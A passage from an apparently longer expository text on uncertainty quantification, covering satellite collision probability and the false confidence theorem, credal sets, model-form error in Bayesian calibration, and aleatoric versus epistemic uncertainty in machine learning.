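The curves give the answer of 0.2 to 0.4, and an analyst loses it only by discarding the curves and keeping only the box. The box gives the same answer as the curves for questions about exceeding a limit, such as the thrust requirement.

If e might change from trial to trial, in some unknown relation to a, Roy and Balch instead put the random quantity in the outer loop and find the range of results for each of its values. In the example, this reversed order gives a probability between 0 and 1 that g lies between 0.8 and 1.2, which is correct in this case because e might cancel a.

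### Satellites on a collision course

The objection to probability distributions so far has been that they add information nobody has. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (2017; journal version 2019), Balch, Martin and Ferson raise the more serious objection that such distributions can lead to confidence in false conclusions.

A conjunction is a close pass between two objects in orbit. Operators estimate both paths from tracking data, describe the error in the relative position with a normal distribution, and calculate the probability that the objects will come closer than their combined radius. Suppose that the combined radius is 5 metres and the estimated miss is 25 metres. The result depends on the standard deviation of the error in each direction:

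| Standard deviation of the error | Calculated probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 8 metres | 0.2% |
| 17.5 metres | 1.5% |
| 100 metres | 0.12% |
| 800 metres | 0.002% |

The calculation spreads a total probability of 1 over all the places where the second object might be. When the error is small, hardly any of that probability falls inside the five-metre circle that counts as a collision. A larger error puts more probability inside the circle, but beyond a certain point it is spread so widely that the circle's share shrinks again. Aerospace engineers call this *probability dilution*, and it seems to imply that poorer tracking makes satellites safer.

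Even a best estimate of a direct hit does not help much. For combined radius R and standard deviation S, the highest probability that the calculation can give is

1 − exp(−R²/(2S²))

If S is ten times R, this is 0.005, so the operator will be at least 99.5 percent confident of safety, whatever the tracking data show. Balch and colleagues point out that ratios above ten are normal, because errors are usually hundreds of metres while satellites are metres across.

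Dilution would make sense if the variation were aleatory. A random push to a satellite on a collision course will probably prevent the collision, and a stronger push is more likely to do so. But recalculating the satellite's path from worse data does not change the path it actually follows.

Operators know that these probabilities tend to be low, and some lower the alarm threshold. A NASA group at Goddard treated any probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91 percent of head-on collisions if S is ten times R, 65 percent if S is twenty times R, and none if S is more than about 34 times R.

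### The false confidence theorem

The theorem extends the satellite problem to almost any inference from data. Take a method that turns data into a smooth probability distribution for an unknown quantity, and choose any level of confidence short of certainty, say 99 percent. There is always some false statement about the quantity to which the method will give at least 99 percent probability, for at least 99 percent of the data sets that might turn up. Formally, for every true value θ, and for every α and p between 0 and 1, there is a set A that does not contain θ such that

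P(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≥ p

Here Bel(A) is the probability that the method assigns to the statement "the quantity lies in A", and P is the probability over the random variation in the data.

Suppose that a rod is exactly 100.03 millimetres long. The statement "the length is not within a millionth of a millimetre of 100.03" is then false. But any smooth distribution an analyst might derive from measurements will give that tiny range very little probability, so the false statement gets a probability close to 1.

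Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether the statements affected by the theorem are of practical interest. The theorem looks almost trivial in the rod example because nobody would ask such a question about a rod. The statements clearly are of practical interest for satellites, since "there will be no collision" means that the relative position lies outside one small circle.

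Their remedy is to draw a region around each satellite's estimated position that has a 99.9 percent chance of containing the true one, and to manoeuvre whenever the two regions overlap. If the errors are normal and unbiased, an operator following this rule will overlook at most about 0.23 percent of real collision courses. The rule works because it lets the operator assign no positive confidence to either a collision or a miss when the regions overlap, whereas the probabilities of the two would have to add up to 1.

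### How Bayesians can reply

A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution, which the data then modify, but that prior does not have to be uniform. *Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020), which is not a defence of Bayesian methods, traces the satellite problem to combining a vague prior for position with a question about distance. A prior that treats every square metre alike favours larger distances. It makes a miss of 100 to 101 metres about 200 times as probable as a miss of less than 1 metre, because the ring between 100 and 101 metres has that much more area than the disc within 1 metre.

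Cunen and colleagues simulated two objects that only just collide. As the measurements became noisier, the average Bayesian probability of a miss rose. Their own frequentist method, which uses how the estimated distance would vary across repeated measurements, wrongly gave more than 95 percent confidence in a miss for only 5 percent of the data sets. Balch and colleagues hold that the theorem applies to methods of this type too. The two positions are compatible, because Cunen and colleagues claim immunity only for statements that a quantity lies in an interval, and the false statement about the rod is not of that form.

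A better Bayesian defence is that the uniform prior may be roughly right for satellites. When two unrelated objects pass within a few kilometres of each other, a direct hit is as likely as a miss at any other particular spot. If so, the calculated probabilities are correct as frequencies. Of a million passes with an estimated miss of 25 metres and an error of 100 metres, about 1,200 will end in a collision. The theorem instead concerns how often the data would raise an alarm in those 1,200 cases. Poor tracking leaves the total number of collisions unchanged but spreads the risk over so many passes that none stands out. An operator can therefore trust 0.12 percent as the risk of this pass, but it is not evidence that the tracking data have ruled out a collision.

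Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian, held that probability is the only sound way to think about uncertainty of any kind. The Bayesian case is strongest when someone has to make a decision. Suppose that a collision would cost 500 million dollars and a manoeuvre 100,000. A collision probability of 0.12 percent means an expected loss of about 600,000 dollars, so the manoeuvre is worthwhile. With an error of 800 metres, the expected loss is below 10,000 dollars and the manoeuvre is not worthwhile, although better tracking might be. An operator who knows only that a collision is possible cannot make this comparison. The overlap rule can also be expensive, because if each position has an error of 100 metres in every direction, the operator has to act on every estimated miss below about 800 metres. Balch and colleagues recommend collecting more data first if there is time.

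Bayesians can model dependence as well. For a sum of ten quantities, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair raises the standard deviation from 0.91 to 2.1. But Ferson points out that a correlation does not fully determine how two quantities depend on each other. In one of his examples, the product of two varying quantities exceeds 14 with probability 6.5 percent if they are independent. Without assuming independence, the probability could be anything from 0 to 25 percent, and trying every correlation from −1 to 1 does not in general find the whole range.

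Finally, bounds can be too wide to act on. Suppose the ten quantities vary and the engineer has learned that each averages 0.5. If nothing is known about their dependence, the sum could still reach 9 in as many as five cases out of nine. Ferson and colleagues answer that their bounds exclude impossible outcomes just as a Monte Carlo calculation does, and that usually only a handful of inputs have much influence on the width. Whether the width matters depends on the decision. If a beam can carry a load of 10, the interval from 0 to 10 is enough to approve it. If it can carry only 9, the interval doesn't show whether it is strong enough, and the engineer must either collect data or buy a stronger beam. An engineer who relied on the figure of 1 in 3.6 million would have approved the weaker beam because of an assumption.

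### Knightian uncertainty and sets of probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. *Knightian uncertainty* now means uncertainty to which an analyst cannot or will not attach a single probability. The analyst can represent it with a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set*. An event's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest probabilities that any distribution in the set gives it. The study of such sets and related methods is called *imprecise probability*.

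Both schools' tools are special cases of a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. A Bayesian's single distribution is a set with one member, and an interval corresponds to the set of all distributions between its limits. The 20 thrust curves are a credal set of intermediate size, and Sahlin's imprecise subjective probabilities are also credal sets.

Decisions with a credal set may need an extra rule. Suppose that the probability of a collision lies between 0.0001 and 0.01, with the same costs as before. The expected loss from doing nothing is then between 50,000 and 5 million dollars, and the manoeuvre costs 100,000, so manoeuvring has the lower expected loss under some distributions but not all. The operator might choose the option with the better worst case, which is to manoeuvre. The drawback of that rule is that the decision depends on the most pessimistic distribution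 that somebody put in the set.

Chowdhary and Dupuis (2018), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, limit the set by distance. They start from a best-guess distribution μ and consider every alternative ν within a certain *relative entropy* R(ν‖μ), which is the average, under ν, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If F is the quantity of interest and c is any positive number, then

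E_ν[F] ≤ (1/c) log E_μ[exp(cF)] + R(ν‖μ)/c

where E means the average under the distribution in the subscript. The right-hand side needs only the best guess and the distance, and the analyst picks the c that makes the bound tightest. For a failure probability, F is 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise. Take a best guess of 0.001 and a maximum distance of 0.01, which is the distance between two bell curves whose centres differ by about a seventh of their standard deviation. The failure probability can then be as high as 0.008, eight times the best guess.

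Someone has to choose the distance. Chowdhary and Dupuis suggest that in regulation the interested parties negotiate it before anyone collects data, to balance the cost of testing against the protection of consumers. If the best guess gives an outcome zero probability, any distribution that gives it a positive probability is infinitely far away, so the bound does not apply to that distribution, whatever finite distance they choose.

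## Errors in the form of the equations

Distributions, intervals and p-boxes describe uncertainty about the numbers that go into a model, but not about its equations. Sargsyan, Huan and Najm (2019) write in *Embedded Model Error Representation for Bayesian Model Calibration* that errors in the equations are often the largest source of uncertainty in predictions about complex physical systems.

### Separating the error into parts

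Let r(x) be the average real outcome under conditions x, such as the stopping distance at a given speed on a given slope. Let f(x, θ) be the exact solution of the model's equations, where θ stands for the parameters, such as the reaction time. The form of the model is wrong if no value of θ makes f(x, θ) equal to r(x) for every x. *General Bayesian L2 calibration of mathematical models* (2021) calls such a model "inexact". The same θ must work for every x because tuning can fit the model to one condition and spoil it for another, as when tuning the deceleration made the level-road equation right on the 6 percent downgrade but wrong on the flat.

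Suppose that θ₀ is the correct set of parameters, θ₁ is the set that the analyst uses, and F is the number that the program prints. Then

r(x) − F = [r(x) − f(x, θ₀)] + [f(x, θ₀) − f(x, θ₁)] + [f(x, θ₁) − F]

The first bracket is the model-form error, the second is the parameter error and the third is the numerical error. A car at 60 miles per hour on the 6 percent downgrade needs 586 feet to stop. The level-road equation with the correct reaction time of 2.2 seconds gives 522 feet, so the model-form error is 64 feet. If the analyst assumes 1.5 seconds, the answer falls by another 62 feet, to 460. The crude program with the one-second time step adds 46 feet, giving 506. The total error is 64 + 62 − 46 = 80 feet. Better data on drivers would remove the 62 feet and a smaller time step would remove the 46, but the model-form error of 64 feet would remain.

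According to *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026), letting the parameters vary cannot fully remove the discrepancy either, even with the best choice of distributions.

### How equations go wrong

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, attributes errors in the form of the equations to "wrong, inaccurate or incomplete science". A finer classification is useful because some of these errors are much easier to find than others.

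A model may omit a process. The simplest model of a falling ball includes gravity but not air resistance. It works for a bowling ball dropped from a low tower, but the National Academies call it clearly insufficient for balls of various sizes and densities.

A model may also include the right process but describe it with the wrong formula. The Academies' improved model of the falling ball has a drag term with a constant friction coefficient, although experience suggests that the coefficient depends on the ball's velocity. Sargsyan and colleagues give a more extreme example, where an analyst fits an exponential growth curve to a quantity that levels off.

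Some models average away detail to save computing time. For example, glaciologists can describe the flow of ice accurately with the nonlinear Stokes equations, but they often use the shallow-shelf approximation because it takes less computation to solve (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, 2025). The approximation treats the ice as moving at the same speed at every depth.

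The equations can also omit a relevant variable. The model of the falling ball includes radius and density but not surface smoothness, so it predicts the same drop time for two balls that differ only in their stitching.

Finally, equations can give wrong answers when somebody uses them in a situation that the modeller did not have in mind. The stopping equation is meant for stationary obstacles. On a single-track road the obstacle may be an oncoming car travelling at 60 miles per hour, and then the two drivers need 1,044 feet between them instead of 522.

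The error from averaging out detail is the easiest of these errors to measure, because the modeller introduced it deliberately and can run the fuller equations on a few cases for comparison. When the equations omit a process or variable that nobody thought of, the modeller has no fuller equations to run, and only measurements can reveal the omission.

Model-form error is sometimes small. *A Frequentist Approach to Computer Model Calibration* (2014) estimated it for MFIX, a program that simulates gas bubbling through a bed of particles, and judged it negligible for practical purposes.

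### Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation

Calibration means adjusting a model's unknown parameters until its output fits measurements. Until about 2001, analysts usually searched for the best-fitting values and then made predictions as if those values were known exactly. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed a method that keeps the remaining uncertainty about the parameters and also tries to correct for faults in the model. They tried it on data from a release of radioactive material at Tomsk in Siberia. The core of the method is one equation:

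measurement = model(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

*Model(x, θ)* is the output of the program under conditions x with the best parameter values θ. *Noise* is the random error of each measurement. It varies between measurements, so averaging many of them removes most of it. *Discrepancy(x)*, usually written δ(x), is the true value minus the model's output under conditions x. It is the same for every measurement at the same x, so averaging does not remove it. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sensitivity* points out that the sign is easy to confuse, since a negative δ(x) means that the model's prediction is too high.

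The function δ is unknown, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over whole curves. The analyst specifies an average curve (usually zero everywhere), how far the real curve is likely to stray from it, and how quickly the curve can bend. Nearby points on the curve have similar values, so a discrepancy measured at x = 2 reveals a lot about the discrepancy at x = 2.1 and hardly anything about the one at x = 20.

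### Parameters without a true value

The equation depends on the best parameter values, and Kennedy and O'Hagan themselves saw a problem with defining them. In a passage that UQ4COVID's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* quotes, they write that an inadequate model's true input values cannot be the ones that give perfect predictions, because no values do. They then ask how anyone can define true values at all.

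*Physical Parameter Calibration* (Li and Xiong, 2022) follows the usual division into physical and tuning parameters. A physical parameter, such as the acceleration due to gravity, has a meaning outside the model, whereas a tuning parameter has none, and its "true" value is whatever makes the model fit best. Many parameters are somewhere in between. Rougier (2009), in *Notes on statistical modelling for complex systems*, observes that because any model involves abstraction, the precise meaning of its parameters is ambiguous.

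O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, has an example with two physical parameters, one of which is hard to define outside the model. Somebody places an object in a hot medium, and the object warms up and then cools as the medium cools. The model for its temperature after time t is

temperature = θ₁ t exp(−θ₂ t)

but the real temperature follows 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). The parameter θ₁ is the rate at which the object heats up at the start. Reality has such a rate too, and it is 10. The parameter θ₂ is the rate of exponential cooling, but the real cooling is not exponential, so reality contains no such number. O'Hagan had to invent a definition, based on the slope of the real curve at one particular point, which gives 0.413.

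He then fitted the model without a discrepancy term to 91 measurements in each of three periods. The table gives the estimates and their standard deviations.

| Period of the measurements | θ₁ (true value 10) | θ₂ (defined as 0.413) | Highest temperature (really 12.17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 ± 0.11 | 0.159 ± 0.049 | 19.42 ± 1.55 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 ± 0.13 | 0.237 ± 0.023 | 14.75 ± 0.38 |
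| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 ± 0.19 | 0.401 ± 0.033 | 11.85 ± 0.08 |

The object and the medium are the same in every row, but the fitted cooling rate more than doubles from the first row to the last. The best-fitting value depends on both the model and the choice of measurements. The last row has nearly the right cooling rate but the worst heating rate, almost 15 standard deviations from the true value, because fitting the later part of the model distorts the early part.

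The standard deviations are so small because an analysis without a discrepancy term treats every misfit as noise. It assumes that the misfits average out, so the uncertainty it calculates shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of measurements. But the misfit caused by a wrong formula remains however many measurements are taken. As data accumulate, the estimate settles on the best-fitting value, which is wrong, and the analyst becomes more certain of it.

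### The simple machine

Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied this effect in detail with an even simpler example. A machine turns effort x into work y. The model is a straight line through the origin, y = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency before any losses. The true value of β is 0.65. But friction wastes more and more of the effort as x increases, and the machine really produces

r(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

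An effort of 4 yields 2.17 units of work, but the line with the true efficiency predicts 2.6. The curve bends so gently that, as O'Hagan remarks, detecting the bend takes a lot of data.

His slides give the estimates of β from an ordinary fit without a discrepancy term, again with standard deviations:

| Number of measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
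| 11 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.529 |

In the last column, the true value of 0.65 is 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and 17 with 91. In the first column, 31 measurements happen to give an estimate of 0.656, close to the true value, and tripling the data makes it worse. Measurements at low effort distort the estimate least because friction has little effect there.

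Predictions have the same problem. With 91 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the fitted line predicts 0.857 ± 0.018 at an effort of 1.5, where the machine produces 0.907. At an effort of 6, the line predicts 3.43 ± 0.07, and the machine produces 3.00.

The straight line would still predict poorly if the true efficiency were known. With β = 0.65 it predicts 3.9 at an effort of 6, which is further off than the best-fitting line's prediction. People often want physical parameters because they expect them to hold in new conditions. The true efficiency does hold, but it gives good predictions only when combined with the right discrepancy, which is −0.9 at an effort of 6.

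Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan next added a vague discrepancy term, a Gaussian process centred on zero. After that they tried an informed one, with four constraints that express what an engineer might know about friction. The discrepancy is zero at x = 0, its slope is also zero there, and it is falling at x = 0.5 and at x = 1.5. The three analyses compare as follows, for measurements at efforts up to 4:

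| | No discrepancy term | Vague discrepancy term | Informed discrepancy term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency β | Narrow range around a wrong value, narrower with more data | Much wider range that still misses 0.65 and does not shrink with more data | Recovers 0.65 |
| Interpolation, at x = 1.5 | Wrong and overconfident | Correct, and better with more data | Correct |
| Extrapolation, at x = 6 | Wrong and overconfident | Wide range, acceptable at 6 but worse further out, no gain from more data | Better prospects, but only with sound knowledge of friction at efforts above 4 |

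The vague discrepancy term greatly improves predictions within the tested range, but it fails to give a good estimate of the efficiency because its distribution is centred on zero. Such a distribution favours small discrepancies, some positive and some negative. The real discrepancy is negative at every effort above zero and reaches −0.43 at x = 4. A line with β = 0.565 leaves a discrepancy of only −0.09 there, so the analysis gives more probability to efficiencies near 0.565.

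The informed term works because its first two constraints set the discrepancy and its slope to zero at the origin. β alone then sets the slope of the real curve there, so measurements at low effort can determine β.

### Why data cannot divide the blame

The failure of the vague term is an instance of a general problem. Take any parameter value θ, however absurd, and define

δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ)

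The model plus this discrepancy equals reality exactly. For the machine at x = 4, an efficiency of 0.5 requires a discrepancy of +0.17, 0.65 requires −0.43, and 0.8 requires −1.03. In all three cases, the model's prediction and the discrepancy add up to 2.17, and a measurement can reveal only this sum. Statisticians call such a model *unidentifiable*, which means that different parameter values imply the same distribution of data.

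Bayesian analysis still produces a distribution for θ, and it is possible to see where that distribution comes from. Suppose that the prior distributions of θ and δ are independent and that unlimited measurements have revealed r exactly at the tested points. Then

p(θ | r) ∝ p(θ) × p_δ(r − f(θ))

Here p(θ) is the prior density of the parameter, and p_δ is the density that the discrepancy prior assigns to the curve left over when the model uses θ. The expression does not depend on the number of measurements. Once the data have fixed r, the two priors determine how much of the misfit is attributed to the parameter and how much to the equations. This explains why the range for β stopped shrinking in the machine example, and why it could still exclude the true value.

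The noise can also be confused with the discrepancy, because a single measurement contains the sum of the two. Repeating the measurement under identical conditions can separate them, since only the noise will change. No similar experiment separates the discrepancy from the parameter, unless the parameter can be measured directly.

The same problem occurs in models of realistic size. Nuclear TALENT's *Discrepancy models for relativistic heavy-ion collisions*, from a course for nuclear physicists, estimates the viscosity of the matter produced when two heavy nuclei collide, in a test where the true viscosity is known. When the data include two measures of how the matter flows, the analysis without a discrepancy term gives very narrow ranges for the viscosity that are completely inconsistent with the true values. Adding a discrepancy term helps only a little, and the 95 percent ranges still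 miss the true value at most temperatures. The model tends to predict too much flow, and the fit appears to compensate by making the matter more viscous.

### Redefining the parameter

One solution is to define the true value of θ as the value that minimises the squared difference between model and reality over the tested conditions. The data can then determine this value, and Li and Xiong call the definition perfect for tuning parameters.

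For the simple machine, the new definition gives 0.566 over efforts from 0 to 4, and a different number over any other range. That is enough for an analyst who only wants a good straight line through that range. But a designer who wants to know how efficient the machine would be with better lubrication needs 0.65, which the new definition does not give.

### Prior knowledge about the discrepancy

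Another response is to add information that the data lack. The four constraints on friction did this for the machine, but they work only if they are true. Suppose that a badly fitted bearing also wasted a tenth of the effort at every level. The real curve would then start with a slope of 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. With the same constraints, the analysis would estimate 0.585 instead of 0.65. More data would reduce the uncertainty around that estimate, and the measurements would not reveal the error.

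It can also be hard to know what to ask an expert. The mogp-emulator documentation page *Why Model Discrepancy?* warns that the discrepancy term is a simple stand-in for an extremely complex difference and has no "true" value. It advises analysts to identify which features of the difference they care about before they assess it.

Li and Xiong reduce the required knowledge to very little. They split the total discrepancy, for a model run with any parameter value θ, into two parts:

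δ(x, θ) = α(x) + b(x)(θ − θ₀)

The function α(x) is the part of the model's error that remains when the parameter has its correct value θ₀. The second part comes from using a wrong parameter and vanishes at θ = θ₀. For a single parameter, data can provably determine θ₀ if b(x) does not average to zero and the analyst specifies in advance c, the integral of α(x) over the tested conditions.

The simple machine shows how much depends on c. Over efforts from 0 to 4, the integral of the real curve is 4.596 and the integral of x is 8, so the method would eventually give

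β = (4.596 − c) / 8

The value 4.596 comes from the data, but the analyst has to choose c. Setting c = −0.604 gives the true answer, 0.65, while c = 0 gives 0.575, which is hardly better than an ordinary fit. Li and Xiong suggest zero as the default when the analyst has no information, and consider it reasonable for many applications. It is not reasonable for friction or air resistance, which always act in the same direction, and Li and Xiong themselves choose a positive c for a falling ball.

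Their first numerical test uses the line θx to model a true function of 3x + sin(2πx), with x between 0 and 1. With 31 measurements and little noise, their method gives an average estimate of 2.997, where an ordinary fit would settle at about 2.52. The default value of c is correct by construction here, because the sine averages to exactly zero over that range. The test therefore shows that the method works when the analyst has the right c, but not how often analysts will have it.

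*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (2026) extends this approach by turning the split into a Bayesian method and adding a residual term for cases where the discrepancy does not change in proportion to the error in the parameter. In a one-dimensional test with a known, chosen truth, the new method and an ordinary best fit both closely matched the truth within the range of the data, and the new method stayed closer to it outside that range. Because the truth was chosen for the test, this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a real system.

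### Corrections inside the model

Sargsyan and colleagues object to adding the correction to the model's output. A correction to one output does not carry over to the model's other outputs, and it can break physical laws that the model respects. For example, a correction fitted to the machine's work might make the model predict some work at zero effort, or more work than the effort put in.

They therefore put the correction inside the model, next to a parameter:

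measurement = model(x, θ + δ) + noise

Here δ is a random quantity rather than a function of x, and the analyst estimates its distribution from the data along with θ. Each prediction comes from running the original equations with a slightly different parameter, so it obeys whatever laws the equations contain. The spread of δ need not shrink to zero as data accumulate, which Sargsyan and colleagues regard as an advantage because more data do not reduce the model's error.

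For the simple machine, this means replacing the single efficiency with a range. The true work per unit of effort falls from 0.65 at very low effort to 0.54 at an effort of 4, so the embedded range is 0.54 to 0.65. At an effort of 1.5, the model then predicts between 0.81 and 0.98 units of work, which includes the real value of 0.907. The range also applies to a new output. If effort and work are both amounts of energy and the difference becomes heat, the model predicts between 1.4 and 1.84 units of heat at an effort of 4, and the real value is 1.83. An output correction fitted to the work would not alone have changed the model's prediction of heat.

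At an effort of 6, however, the same range gives predictions between 3.24 and 3.9, while the machine produces 3.00. The embedded correction is very easy to apply to new conditions, but nothing guarantees that it is wide enough there. It is also less precise within the tested range, where a Gaussian process would eventually converge to the exact value of 0.907.

The method also wrongly treats a systematic error as random. The machine produces 2.17 units of work every time the effort is 4. An analyst who adds up a hundred runs and draws a new efficiency for each will expect the errors to cancel, but they accumulate. The analyst has to draw one efficiency and use it for all hundred runs.

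Sargsyan and colleagues acknowledge that widening the uncertainty does not necessarily make an inadequate model more valid, and that the choice of which parameter to disturb depends on the problem. A sensitivity analysis finds the parameters that most influence the output, but it uses the model and no data. If the fault lies elsewhere in the equations, disturbing an influential parameter may cover the misfit even though that parameter did not cause it.

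### Resampling the model's own solutions

Engineers' models of structures often have thousands or millions of variables and are too slow to run repeatedly. Engineers can build a faster *reduced-order* model from snapshots, which are solutions of the full model at various times or for various inputs. A standard calculation finds a few patterns that account for most of the variation among the snapshots, and the reduced model describes every state as a combination of those patterns. For a vibrating beam, the patterns might be its three or four main bending shapes.

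Yadav and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Stochastic Subspaces via the Bootstrap Method for Characterizing Model Error*, make the patterns random. Their method uses the bootstrap, a statistical technique that draws new samples from an existing one:

1. Draw a new set of snapshots at random from the original set, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Calculate the main patterns of the new set and build a reduced model from them.
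3. Run this reduced model and record its prediction.
4. Repeat many times, and use the spread of the predictions as the estimate of model error.

The method has one adjustable parameter, while earlier methods of this type generally needed more. It does not assume that the snapshots follow a normal distribution. It also preserves simple physical constraints, such as a beam being clamped at one end, in every resampled model if they hold in every snapshot. In numerical examples from mechanics, Yadav and Zhang obtained reliable uncertainty ranges that were narrower than those from their previous method.

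Yadav and Zhang distinguish between characterising a model's error, which means estimating how large it is, and correcting it. The bootstrap method only characterises the error. It avoids the identification problem because it does not try to separate the effects of wrong parameters from those of wrong equations, which they consider often infeasible. It therefore cannot give an engineer the true stiffness of a joint.

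The method is good at measuring the reduced model's error relative to the full model, since the snapshots contain that information. Yadav and Zhang also propose it for the gap between the model and observed data, but their description of it as "assumption-free" is too generous here, because every resampled pattern is a combination of solutions of the full model. If the full model leaves out a way the beam can twist, no snapshot contains that twist and resampling cannot produce it.

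In the simple machine, the snapshots would all be straight lines through the origin, so resampling them would give the same line every time, with zero spread.

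## Uncertainty measures in machine learning and the errors they miss

Resampling the simple machine's straight-line model gave zero spread because every resampled model was the same line. The most popular uncertainty measures in machine learning have a similar weakness because they rely on disagreement within a group of models, and those models often make the same mistake.

A machine learning model gets most of its content from data. A neural network is a flexible formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples. Many networks are classifiers, which output a probability for each possible label, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog".

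### How the field adopted the distinction

Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019, journal version 2021) illustrates the distinction between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty with a weather forecaster. She may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50 percent, or she may give 20 percent as a best guess from very little data.

According to *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith and colleagues, 2024), a few machine-learning researchers used the terms "aleatory" (usually written "aleatoric") and "epistemic" from about 2012. They became popular after work by Yarin Gal in 2016 and a 2017 paper on computer vision by Alex Kendall and Gal. In Kendall and Gal's method, a network that predicts a number also predicts a variance for it. If two such networks estimate the distance to a parked car as 20 and 24 metres,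 each with a variance of 4, the aleatory estimate is the average of the predicted variances, which is 4. The epistemic estimate is the variance of the two predicted distances, which is also 4.

The calculation needs more than one model. The simplest source is a *deep ensemble*, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. A *Bayesian neural network* instead has a probability distribution over its weights, and each draw from that distribution is a complete network. Calculating the exact distribution is impractical for large networks, so researchers approximate it. In Monte Carlo dropout, for example, they train one network and run it many times on the same input, switching off a different random selection of its units each time. All these methods produce a probability distribution over predictions, which *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025)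 calls a second-order distribution.

### Splitting the entropy

For labels, the usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. It is zero when the outcome is certain and highest when all labels are equally probable. With two labels, one of which has probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An analyst with several models averages their probabilities and splits the entropy of that average into two parts:

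entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + disagreement

The first part is the aleatory estimate and the second is the epistemic one. Mathematicians call the disagreement term the *mutual information* between the label and the choice of model. Three cases show how the split works for a photograph that could show a cat or a dog:

| Probability of "cat" | Total | Aleatory estimate | Epistemic estimate |
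|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 from one model, 0.1 from the other | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 from every model | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 from every model, but it is a dog | 0.08 bits | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first case, the average probability is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement between the models. Those 0.53 bits also measure how much we would learn about the models from one label. If both models start out equally credible, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. If the animal turns out to be a cat, the odds become 9 to 1 in favour of the first model, and the uncertainty falls by 0.53 bits, to 0.47.

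In the second case, every model gives each animal a probability of one half, perhaps because the photograph is too dark, and the whole bit of uncertainty counts as aleatory.

In the third case, both estimates are close to zero, and they would be the same if the photograph did show a cat. A common scoring rule penalizes a prediction by −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label. If the models' probabilities are right, the average penalty equals the entropy, 0.08 bits. The penalty for this photograph is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much.

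Model-form error can lead many models to make the same mistake. Suppose a type of model can separate cats from dogs only with a straight border, but the true border is curved. With plenty of data, every model of this type will learn nearly the same straight line. If the true border curves far enough from that line, some dogs will lie deep in the region that all the models label as cats. Adding more models of the same type cannot reveal the error, because they will mislabel those dogs too.

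The split is debatable even when the model's form is correct. If an analyst treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the formula attributes 0.72 bits to chance and only 0.28 to ignorance. If only p = 0 and p = 1 remain, and both are equally plausible, it attributes the whole bit to ignorance. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out that another school measures ignorance by how many models are still plausible. By that measure, ignorance is greatest in the first case and close to zero in the second.

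### Bias that disagreement leaves out

Machine-learning researchers have their own terms for errors in a model's form. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) uses "model uncertainty" for doubt about which type of model is right, and "approximation uncertainty" for doubt about how close the trained model is to the best one of its type.

Kirchhof and colleagues describe a dispute about whether error caused by the choice of model type is aleatory or epistemic. One definition of aleatory uncertainty is the risk of error that the best model of the chosen type would still have with unlimited data. The mistakes a classifier makes because it can only draw straight borders would then count as aleatory. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that a modeller can choose a more powerful type of model, which makes the error reducible and therefore epistemic. Roy and Oberkampf likewise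 classify model-form uncertainty as epistemic.

Jiménez and colleagues argue that the usual measures miss such errors. They start from a standard result in statistics:

expected loss = noise + bias + variance

Variance is how much the trained models' predictions scatter around their average, and bias is the gap between that average and the truth. Disagreement among the models can estimate only the variance, because calculating the bias requires knowing the truth.

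Large neural networks can be biased even though they can approximate almost any function. With finite data, researchers have to use regularisation, which means penalties and other devices that stop a network from fitting all the noise in the data, and these cause systematic error. This is not strictly model-form error, because some setting of the weights would give the right answer, but it has the same effect on the uncertainty measures.

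Much of the bias then ends up in the aleatory estimate. A network learns its variance from the gaps between its predictions and the data, so the result is roughly

learned variance = noise variance + (error in the prediction)²

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the learned variance is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, a standard deviation of 0.51. An analyst would take this for irreducible noise five times as large as the real noise, although most of it is error that a better model could remove.

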